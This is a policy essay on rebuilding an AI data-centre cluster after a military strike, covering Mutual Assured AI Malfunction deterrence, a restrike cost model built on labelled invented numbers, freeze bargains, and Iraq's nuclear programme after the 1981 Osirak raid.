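# Rebuilding a struck AI cluster under the threat of repeated strikes

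## What a strike on an AI cluster destroys and what survives

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips, in one or more linked buildings, with the power, cooling and network that let the chips work together on one task. Companies use clusters to train AI models, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside a program until it performs well, and then to run those models for customers. The biggest clusters are now among the largest industrial projects in the world, and they have begun to look like targets. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College point out that data centres are large, fixed and costly to build. Iranian missiles and drones hit several commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026. A state that loses a cluster this way has to decide whether to rebuild it while the attacker can still reach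 the site, and that decision depends largely on what it has lost.

### The parts of a cluster

The main chips in an AI cluster are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Many are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. They sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall, and a current Nvidia rack holds 72 of them. The chips are placed close together because they constantly exchange data, and a fast network connects the racks.

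All this takes a great deal of electricity in a small space. One such rack draws over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which is enough for 100 American homes and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre uses. Fans cannot carry away heat that dense. Instead a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. The power comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators for emergencies. (The plans for one data centre that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 of those generators.)

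The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, estimates the power capacity of the site's computing hardware at 1,246 megawatts. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. The site's estimated computing power equals that of nearly 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia accelerator now used as a unit of measurement. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

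The best-documented case for cost is Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses. Epoch AI estimates that the site requires $32 billion for construction and equipment, 3.5 square kilometres of land, and a few thousand construction workers. The computing equipment is by far the biggest expense.

A site of this kind is hard to hide. Outside observers can detect its construction work, power lines, deliveries and heat, and its rows of chillers are plainly visible in satellite pictures, so Epoch AI considers the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project somewhat inapt.

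### What is gone and what is left

A strike that wrecks the computing halls destroys the accelerators, racks and network, and may kill the people on shift. A lighter strike that cuts the site's local power, water or data links can stop the cluster but leave most of its chips intact. The owner can recover from the lighter strike with repairs, but after the heavier one it has to buy new accelerators, the most expensive part of the cluster.

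The model itself may survive a strike. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and weights are information. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose strategy paper is discussed in the next few pages, contrast weights, which anyone who has them can copy, with chips, which are physical goods. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Most of the work in an interrupted training run may also be recoverable. Operators save their progress at intervals in files called checkpoints, and if a recent checkpoint exists at another site, the owner loses only the work done since.

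A copy survives only if someone has stored it out of the attacker's reach, but each additional copy is another that a spy might steal. A developer worried mainly about theft will keep few copies in few places, which makes it easier for missiles to destroy all of them.

Software and training data survive under the same conditions. Most researchers survive too, because they don't need to work near the machines. An attacker who wanted to eliminate their expertise would have to target them separately. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the assassination of AI researchers as a separate item among the things a rival might do.

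Chips at other sites would survive a strike on one cluster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites in its database held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, so more than half was elsewhere. Individual developers also spread their work across sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user at six of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s around the end of 2025. Abilene then held the equivalent of roughly 250,000, or about 15%. Abilene has since grown about fourfold. Whether losing it would now hurt OpenAI more depends on how fast the company's other sites have grown, but OpenAI would still have substantial computing capacity. A government could also requisition chips for OpenAI from other users, since the same analysis concludes that most AI computing capacity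 probably does not go to the leading developers.

Scattered chips are a poor substitute for a cluster, though, at least for the largest jobs. Developers can train one model across several distant sites, but Epoch AI notes that networking between them adds points of failure, and its best guess is that single-site training will remain the norm for a couple of years. A state that has lost its biggest cluster can therefore keep running its existing models and train smaller ones, but it may have to postpone its next big one.

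A strike on a nuclear programme can destroy its product as well as its equipment. An enrichment hall uses centrifuges to spin uranium gas and concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. If a strike destroys the hall, blueprints and trained engineers can survive, as with a cluster, but the state has to build new centrifuges and enrich more uranium. A reactor and its fuel also have to be physically replaced. A cluster's accelerators are like centrifuges in that every replacement has to be manufactured, but the cluster produces a file, and its owner can keep copies elsewhere.

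So timing matters a great deal to an attacker. A strike before a training run finishes can delay the model, while a later strike can take away the machines that run it at scale, but the model still exists. However, the weights are useless without accelerators to run them, and they become outdated. Unlike enriched uranium, which is just as useful after five years in storage, a five-year-old AI model is obsolete.

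### Why a rival might strike anyway

If so much survives, why would anyone bother? The best-known answer comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. The name echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Set out premise by premise, the argument goes roughly like this:

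1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower every other state. Or it could lose control of the system, which would be as bad for its rivals.
2. Rivals would therefore see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and would act before it succeeded.
3. They have the means to act, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attack, because the infrastructure is exposed.
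4. The damage would last, because the infrastructure is slow to replace.
5. A state that understands all this will not make the bid, or will give it up.

The argument fails without the premise that replacement is slow. If a state could restore a ruined cluster in a month, sabotage would be too small a setback to make anyone abandon a bid for world dominance. MAIM relies largely on deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening punishment. It also involves some punishment, since *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes in its summary of the idea that such attacks carry a threat of wider military escalation.

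In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reduces the argument to three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone gets superintelligence, 60% that China then attacks, and 60% that the US then backs down. Together these give a probability of roughly 25%, based on what he acknowledges are his own judgments. His definitions are more useful here than his odds. He counts the claim about Chinese attacks as true only if they delay American AI development by at least six months, so it depends partly on how quickly the US recovers. He also notes that the US might not back down because it could continue in hardened underground data centres or by training across many sites.

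Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres above ground are exposed to attack, but they doubt that building underground is a good alternative. They estimate that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. If a normal build takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach understandings against fortifying their data centres, because states could not deter a project that they could not sabotage.

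There may be a serious objection to that last point. A state that only partly protects its AI projects may remove only a rival's milder options. If the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage but remained within reach of missiles, MAIM would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the claim as one about threats, arguing that capable nations would likely threaten to sabotage a project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. If a cluster has been struck, that threat has failed: the state went ahead with the project and the rival carried out the threat. Whether the argument still works after that depends on what happens to what is left of the cluster.

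### One strike or many

A single strike sets the owner back by about the rebuild time, the months from the strike until equivalent capacity is working again, less whatever the owner can make up with its surviving chips. Nobody has yet had to rebuild a gigawatt cluster after an attack, so the nearest guide is how long new ones take. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. SpaceXAI's first cluster, Colossus 1, went up in only 122 days, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls astonishing. A rebuild might go faster than a first build because the designs, the permits and perhaps the power lines already exist, or slower if contractors and insurers are reluctant to return to a recently bombed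 site.

Rebuilding the lost capacity also wouldn't restore a state's position relative to its rivals if they kept building. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, the world's largest cluster at the end of a two-year rebuild would have about eleven times the capacity of the largest on the day of the strike. Even a modest delay could greatly help a rival that kept building.

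But a single strike still only causes a delay. To prevent recovery, an attacker has to mount a sustained campaign and be ready to restrike, which means attacking the site again, or its replacement, after repair or rebuilding has begun. This is far more demanding, because the attacker has to find and reach each new site and accept the risk of war every time. Simulations of strikes on national computing capacity treat one-off and persistent attacks as separate cases for much the same reason. MAIM needs at least the credible prospect of such a campaign if it is to hold for decades, because a determined state can recover from one strike.

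The defender can make the campaign harder in several ways. Hardening uses burial, concrete, air defence or spare systems to make a site more difficult to destroy. Concealment keeps a rival from learning where a site is, what it does or how far the work has got. Dispersal spreads capacity over several sites so that no single strike removes most of it. All three cost money and very probably take time, which is what a state that has just lost its cluster has least of. The quickest option may well be to rebuild on the old plot, next to the old substation, but the attacker already knows that location.

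That leaves a struck state with three questions. Would rebuilding in plain view draw another strike? If so, how much would rebuilding quickly help, given that the new cluster may only be destroyed sooner? And if the old site is too dangerous, where should the state rebuild?

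## How a rival decides whether to strike a rebuilt site

The attacker decides in stages whether to strike again at a site being rebuilt in plain view. It notices the work, judges what the site is for, and estimates how soon the site will matter. Then it considers a strike and, if one looks worthwhile, chooses when to act.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker already knows the site's location, so it will almost certainly notice a rebuild there. If Epoch AI can track such sites from public evidence, an intelligence agency presumably can too.

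Purpose is much harder to judge. A hall full of accelerators looks the same from above whether it is used to train a military model or to answer customers' questions, and the owner can switch between the two without altering the building. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Its civilian and military uses are so alike that telling them apart would require deep access to a country's military and commercial secrets. The owner's assurances don't settle much either. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Iran, which has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful but would say the same if the programme were meant to shift the balance of power.

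Political scientists have built formal models of this problem. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be worse off fighting later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider a state that may arm and a rival that may attack to stop it. Arming isn't worth the money if

δ × [w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k

as Debs and Monteiro (2016) put it, with slightly different notation, in the online appendix. Here w(1) is what the state could expect from a war if it had the new weapon, and w(0) what it could expect without it. The factor δ shrinks the gain because it comes later, and k is the cost of the weapon. If the gain exceeds the cost, the outcome depends on what the rival can see. A rival that sees everything can threaten to attack, the threat prevents the arming, and peace holds. But if the rival might miss the work, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the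 world with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, and so may attack without conclusive evidence.

A rebuilt cluster fits neither case neatly, because a rival can see the building but not how it is used. Openness about construction therefore gives the owner only part of the protection that the model predicts. The owner is also rebuilding after an attack, perhaps because it doubts that the attacker will strike again or thinks that another strike would achieve too little to be worth carrying out.

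Next the attacker has to estimate how much time it has. A rival that plans on an average build time would have less time than it expected if the owner matched the 122 days SpaceXAI took to build its first cluster. A working cluster isn't immediately a threat, though. In a 2026 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most tasks, would still have to apply it before it brought wealth or power. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for a shorter delay. They think a country whose AI systems did all of its AI research could get far ahead of its rivals, and they cite projections that superintelligence would follow within months to years from that point.

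An attacker that can't see the work inside the building has to guess where the owner falls on this range. Jason Ross Arnold raises this problem as an objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. The objection is stronger for a rebuilt site, because an owner that has lost one cluster has good reason to reveal less about the next.

### The condition for a restrike

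With those estimates in hand, the attacker can compare gains and costs. A restrike makes sense if

chance of success × months of delay gained × value of one month's delay > cost of the attack

The cost includes the operation itself and the expected retaliation, which is the chance of retaliation multiplied by the harm it would do.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rebuild takes 18 months, and the attacker expects that a successful strike just before the site starts working would delay the owner by another 18. The attacker puts the chance of success at 60% and values each month of delay at $2 billion, so the strike is worth an average of 0.6 × 18 × 2 = $21.6 billion. The operation would cost $5 billion, and a 40% chance of retaliation that would do $30 billion of damage adds an average of $12 billion. The total expected cost is $17 billion, which is less than the strike is worth,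 so the attacker strikes. It would break even if a successful strike caused a delay of just over 14 months.

No government would have figures this precise, and a cautious leader might give a small chance of disaster more weight than it gets in an average. The condition is still useful because it shows which judgments a decision to strike depends on.

It resembles a threshold in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike on the enemy's nuclear arsenal pays only if the prize exceeds

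V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the arsenal, I is the cost of attacking, and D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails. As π approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit, so a country with a secure arsenal is safe from such a strike. The formula counts D only when the strike fails, because a successful one leaves the victim nothing to retaliate with. But destroying a cluster leaves the owner's missiles where they were. The attacker therefore has to count the whole of the expected retaliation, even if it is certain of hitting the target.

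Karl Mueller, a researcher at the US research organisation RAND, notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a low chance of success discourages an attack only if attacking costs something. Suppose a covert act of sabotage has a 5% chance of causing a six-month delay. If each month of delay is still worth $2 billion, that chance is worth $600 million, and an attacker confident of staying anonymous might spend only a small fraction of that on the attempt. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Even so, a visible rebuild will probably provoke sabotage well before missile strikes.

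The threat of retaliation in kind may not do much to deter the attacker either. Mueller points out that a state losing the AI race might gladly give up its own clusters if the leader lost its better ones. To deter such a state, the owner would have to threaten something other than data centres, and the attacker may doubt that the owner would escalate that far.

### How rebuild speed changes the motive

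A faster rebuild brings the danger back sooner, which gives the attacker more reason to strike again. But it also shortens the delay each strike causes, so a strike achieves less. Whether faster rebuilding makes another strike more likely depends on which effect is stronger.

Whether a rival strikes a rebuilt site depends on how long it needs to build a comparable system of its own. Suppose the attacker in the invented example expects to have one 36 months after the first strike and gains nothing from delaying the owner after that. It strikes again when the new site is about to start working, and the owner takes as long to rebuild as it did the first time. The other numbers are unchanged.

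| Rebuild time | Useful delay from one restrike | Expected value | Cost | Worth striking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9 months | $10.8 billion | $17 billion | No |
| 18 months | 18 months | $21.6 billion | $17 billion | Yes |
| 30 months | 6 months | $7.2 billion | $17 billion | No |

A restrike is worthwhile to the attacker only if the rebuild takes between about 14 and 22 months. An owner that needs 30 months is in little danger, because its site would return only six months before the end of the 36-month period the attacker cares about. An owner that needs nine months poses the biggest threat, since its cluster would work for 27 of the 36 months if left alone. But keeping that cluster out of action for the whole period would take at least three restrikes, none of them worth carrying out. An owner that cuts its rebuild time from 30 months to 18 therefore becomes a target, and would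 have to get well below 14 months to be safe again.

Quick replacement is a form of deterrence by denial. Mueller lists the capacity to rebuild alongside concealment, hardening and active defence as ways to make a preventive attack look pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) uses similar reasoning to propose a wider strategy for the United States, which would make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict whatever course the race takes. However, quick replacement deters only if the attacker believes the owner can do it. An owner that could rebuild in nine months but appears to need 18 will still attract a strike. Keeping spare accelerators and standby sites secret may protect them, but it also prevents a rival from seeing how little a strike would achieve.

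The result also depends on how much the attacker values each month of delay. At $4 billion a month instead of $2 billion, even the nine-month owner would be worth striking, because the expected value would rise to $21.6 billion. If the attacker thought the cluster was about to produce something that would end the attacker's independence, almost any delay would justify a strike. Quick replacement therefore works much better against a rival that fears a disadvantage than against one that fears for its survival, which is the rival Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind.

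James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power with any confidence, so such a power could still resist coercion. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival should put a fairly modest value on each month of delay. But Mueller warns that decisions depend on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that disagreed with Fearon would act on its own estimate.

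### Striking early or waiting

An attacker that has decided a restrike could be worthwhile can hit the site early, when there is little more than foundations, or wait until the owner has installed the accelerators.

An early strike destroys little. If the builders are six months into an 18-month project, the owner loses roughly those six months and can start again with the same plans. At $2 billion a month, even a strike certain to succeed would be worth only $12 billion to the attacker, less than the $17 billion cost in the example. The owner also keeps any accelerators that haven't arrived and can send them elsewhere. An attacker that waits until shortly before the site starts working destroys more months of work and the most expensive equipment.

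Waiting also gives the attacker time to learn what the site is for. If it strikes when only the foundations have been laid, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre. The owner might also run short of money or agree to talks while the attacker waits.

But waiting is risky for the attacker. The owner may add air defences as the site becomes more valuable. At month 15, a strike with a 60% chance of success would be worth $18 billion, enough to justify the attack. If the chance fell to 40% by month 18, the strike would be worth only $14.4 billion and the attacker would have missed its opportunity. A later strike may also kill more people and bring heavier retaliation, because more people work at a finished site than at an empty one awaiting its equipment.

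The attacker may also misjudge when to strike. Large clusters often start working hall by hall, so there may be no single opening day, and once the owner has trained a model, it can copy the weights to another site. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes an extreme version of this risk, in which a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

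The best time for the attacker to strike is probably late in construction, before the owner has fully protected the site. The owner can make that moment hard to identify by installing defences early or by bringing accelerators into use in small batches. An earlier strike makes more sense if the attacker expects to lose the ability to monitor the project, or if it thinks hitting an unfinished building would provoke much less retaliation.

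### Is a second strike easier than the first?

A state that has struck once will probably find it politically easier at home to strike again. Its leaders have already told the public that the cluster was intolerable, so if they tolerate a replacement they will look weak or look as if they were wrong the first time. The first attack has also broken whatever taboo there was. Delaney makes a similar point about a war over Taiwan. He thinks Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun.

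Early in the war in the Gulf, Iran hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Emily Harding reports in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that a news outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology facilities that Iran planned to strike. Iran was therefore still willing to threaten such sites after its first attacks. But the list appeared during the war and covered sites in four countries, so it is weak evidence of how a state would treat one rebuilt site after the fighting had stopped.

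Apart from the attacker's own politics, most things make a second strike harder than the first. The attacker has used up some of its best munitions, which take time to replace. The owner has learned how the first attack got through and can fix that weakness. Foreign governments that accepted a single strike as an emergency measure may be less willing to tolerate one every 18 months, and the attacker may need their bases or airspace.

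The threat of retaliation could deter a second strike more or less than it deterred the first, depending on how the owner responded. If the owner did nothing, the attacker will expect it to do nothing again, whereas a forceful response will lead the attacker to expect more retaliation than it did before. An owner that hesitated the first time may also have changed its policy since. Harding wants the US government to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the country, and to respond with decisive force the first time that policy is tested. A rival planning a restrike would have to take such a declaration seriously, even if it was made only after the first attack.

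The rival's domestic politics favour a second strike, but the military and diplomatic consequences are likely to be worse than those of the first, unless the owner did not respond to the first strike. That response may therefore do more to protect the rebuilt site than anything the owner builds there.

### Would a nuclear-armed rival strike even once?

Many critics of MAIM think the sequence is unlikely to begin, at least between nuclear powers. Unlike the Gulf states that Iran attacked, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so a strike on one of their clusters would carry some risk of nuclear war. If the attacker in the example also saw a 1% chance of a war that would cost it $10 trillion, the expected cost of a strike would rise by $100 billion. To justify a strike that buys 18 months, the attacker would have to value each month at almost $11 billion, more than five times as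 much as before.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists the risk of escalation among its main objections to sabotage. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a missile strike on a data centre to be more dangerous still. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a strike would achieve enough, since the owner could rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere.

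Mazarr, who also works at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. In his view, each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

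Critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the points at which a rival would act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a recognisable red line, and that vague threats can deter too. For example, the United States has never specified exactly what would trigger its response to a cyberattack, yet nobody has brought down its power grid with one. They accept that attacking a data centre now seems extreme, but expect that to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression. They also recommend that a state escalate in steps, beginning with limited sabotage to give its rival time to back down.

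One objection to MAIM is that a determined state will carry on regardless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop that state. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would warn others of its intentions. This is a substantial retreat from the idea that sabotage prevents a bid for dominance, but it is more plausible.

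Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on retaliation is weaker. They say that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM works through pre-emption and doesn't need a threat of retaliation. The side that sabotages doesn't need such a threat, but the critics are worried that the side that loses its cluster will retaliate, and fear of this could deter even well-justified sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is a poor guide here because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The escalation ladder helps with cyberattacks and other deniable sabotage, but it doesn't make a missile strike on a nuclear power much safer.

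Such strikes have nevertheless entered the policy debate. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents and hazards, records that the CNAS report suggested striking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. It also records wide criticism of the idea as reckless. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a deterrence dynamic and do not advocate attacks.

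The critics are probably right that a first missile strike between nuclear powers is unlikely, but that offers limited reassurance to a state that has already lost a cluster to one. Its rival has shown that it values delay highly or fears retaliation less than the critics assume, and this will probably still be true when the replacement is nearly ready. Mazarr's point about scale is more reassuring, because a rival that could hit one large site may be unable to keep hitting every new one.

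### When an agreement could replace a restrike

A strike is an expensive way to gain time, which leaves room for a bargain. In the original example, the strike is worth $21.6 billion to the attacker and costs $17 billion, for a net gain of $4.6 billion. If the owner offered to stop building and the attacker fully trusted the offer, a freeze of 2.3 months would be worth as much to the attacker as the strike. If the attacker thought there was an even chance that the owner would cheat from the first day, it would want 4.6 months. The owner faces a 60% chance of losing 18 months, an expected loss of about 11 months, plus the accelerators. A freeze longer than the attacker's minimum but shorter than about 11 months could leave both sides better off than a strike.

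When the freeze ends, the attacker faces the same decision again, perhaps against a better-defended site, and the owner has no guarantee that its restraint will make it any safer. A short freeze therefore makes sense mainly if it gives the two sides time to negotiate a longer one, or if the attacker expects to worry less later because it is catching up. A longer freeze probably has to bind both sides. Delaney thinks a state that sabotaged its rival's AI while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation. But he also expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would accept limits on its own development in return for an American slowdown. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds in a series of game models that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

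Both sides also need to be able to check compliance. A freeze on construction is the easiest to check because satellite images can show whether work has stopped. A promise to run a finished cluster only for civilian purposes is far harder to verify. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that government and industry jointly develop the verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre, while intelligence agencies find ways to monitor computing capacity without the other side's help. Until such tools exist, a freeze on construction is a more realistic substitute for a restrike than a limit on use.

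Pressure short of war may also help a rival judge the owner's intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a formal model of a declining state that practises limited containment of a rising one. Containment reduces what a hostile state could gain by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. A rival could likewise keep some export controls in place while it watched how the owner behaved under a freeze.

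The owner, however, has a good reason to fear inspectors. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein worried that weapons inspectors would record where Iraq kept its arms and that his enemies would use the information. He obstructed the inspectors, which made Iraq look more dangerous than it was. A state that has just lost a cluster would have the same worry about inspectors at its new one. A freeze at one site would not cover chips elsewhere, so the attacker would want to know where those were too.

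## Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak strike

After Israel bombed its main nuclear reactor in June 1981, Iraq tried to rebuild both openly and in secret. France never replaced the reactor, but the secret programme grew much larger than the one Israel had attacked. It had not produced a bomb when war interrupted it in 1991. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or encouraged one.

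### Three attacks on one reactor

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, known as Osirak, and a second, smaller reactor. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons. But a reactor fuelled with uranium can make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005).

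The first attack on the reactor came in April 1979, when Israeli agents set off explosives next to its core in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer, where it was awaiting shipment. The blast damaged the core but didn't destroy it, according to Jeffrey Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025). *Air Strike at Osirak* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) puts the resulting delay at six months.

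Iran made the next attempt in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded it, when Iranian jets attacked the nuclear complex at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the reactor now stood. The CIA judged that they had hit "only secondary buildings". The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *France to Renew Work on Nuclear Reactor in Iraq* reported that the concrete dome over the reactor suffered slight damage and that French staff left overland for Jordan. Iraq asked several times for work to resume, and France agreed. By June 1981 about 100 French technicians were working on the reactor, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

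In October 1980, within weeks of Iran's failed attack on the reactor, Israel's cabinet secretly decided to strike it. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs in 80 seconds, and 14 of them hit the reactor. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. It left the small reactor and an Italian-built laboratory intact.

Osirak survived two attacks before a third destroyed it, and work resumed openly after each of the first two. This supports the worry that visible rebuilding invites another strike. Israel also waited until late in construction. Its intelligence service expected the reactor to start up between July and November 1981, and Israel wanted to bomb it before the fuel became dangerously radioactive. The timing was also political, because Prime Minister Menachem Begin expected to lose the June election to Shimon Peres, who opposed the strike.

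Iraq seems to have learned little about air defence from the Iranian raid. When the Israeli jets arrived, the anti-aircraft gunners were eating supper in the cafeteria and their radars were switched off.

### Why France never rebuilt the reactor

Iraq soon announced that it would rebuild the reactor, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay. Only France was likely to do the work. Iraq had paid twice the going rate for the original reactor. A member of its nuclear team, quoted by the Manhattan Institute, later explained why by asking, "After all, who else was going to sell us a nuclear reactor?"

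France was at first willing to help, and in the summer of 1981 it reached a political agreement with Iraq that opened the way to rebuilding the reactor. In January 1982 the French foreign minister told parliament that any new reactor would run on a fuel called caramel, according to JTA's *France Places Conditions on Reconstructing Iraq’s Nuke Reactor* (1982). The original fuel was 93% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and Iraq could in principle have used it directly in a weapon. Caramel contained less than 10%, too little for a bomb. France also wanted to keep experts at the site permanently.

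Iraq insisted on the original fuel. By March the talks had stalled, mainly over this point, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France talks nuclear power with Israel, but stalls out with Iraq*. Reiter cites a *Financial Times* report of January 1984 that France had shelved the plan. Jacques Chirac had been prime minister when France sold the reactor, and he held the office again in 1987. That year he denied having secretly promised Saddam a replacement and called the matter "definitely closed", according to JTA's *France Denies Promise to Iraq to Help Rebuild Nuclear Reactor* (1987).

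The war with Iran was another obstacle. It kept European engineers away and left Iraq short of money for nuclear research, according to a history by the US National Security Archive that Shafaq News (2021) republished.

Iraq had good reason to fear another Israeli raid. After the attack, Begin declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now known as the Begin doctrine (*Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) treats fear of another attack and a lack of willing suppliers as separate reasons why a state might not rebuild. The evidence suggests that the lack of a willing supplier, rather than fear, kept Iraq from rebuilding Osirak. Iraq kept asking for a reactor that everyone could see, and it argued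 with France about the fuel, not about how exposed the site was.

Because of the French terms, Israel never had to decide whether to bomb the reactor a second time. It is unknown whether Israel would have attacked a rebuilt Osirak that ran on low-enriched "caramel" fuel, but the presence of French technicians and IAEA inspectors had not prevented the first strike.

### The secret programme

Fear of another raid shaped what Iraq built after Osirak. Saddam had jailed the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back to work on the nuclear programme, which Jafar later ran. According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation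 Treaty. Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb went on out of their sight.

Without a reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium for a bomb, raising the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to about 90%. Saddam had his scientists try several methods at once, as American scientists had done during the Second World War. One method used the calutron, which fires electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so those atoms land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The other main method was the gas centrifuge, for which Iraq obtained technology from West Germany.

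Iraq did its calutron work at Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and Tuwaitha, and its weapons work at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa, according to an account of the later inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). So Iraq hid part of its enrichment programme at Tuwaitha, the complex that Israel had bombed.

Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The encyclopedia entry *Operation Opera* attributes the same figures to the recollection of someone who took part, so they may be too high. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi*, puts the number at 5,000 people. Even this lower figure is more than ten times the 400 scientists in the programme before the raid.

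Iraq also prepared for another attack. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraqi engineers to scatter and disguise industrial sites and to hide heat sources from reconnaissance. It showed them how to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave enough of the structure standing to be rebuilt quickly.

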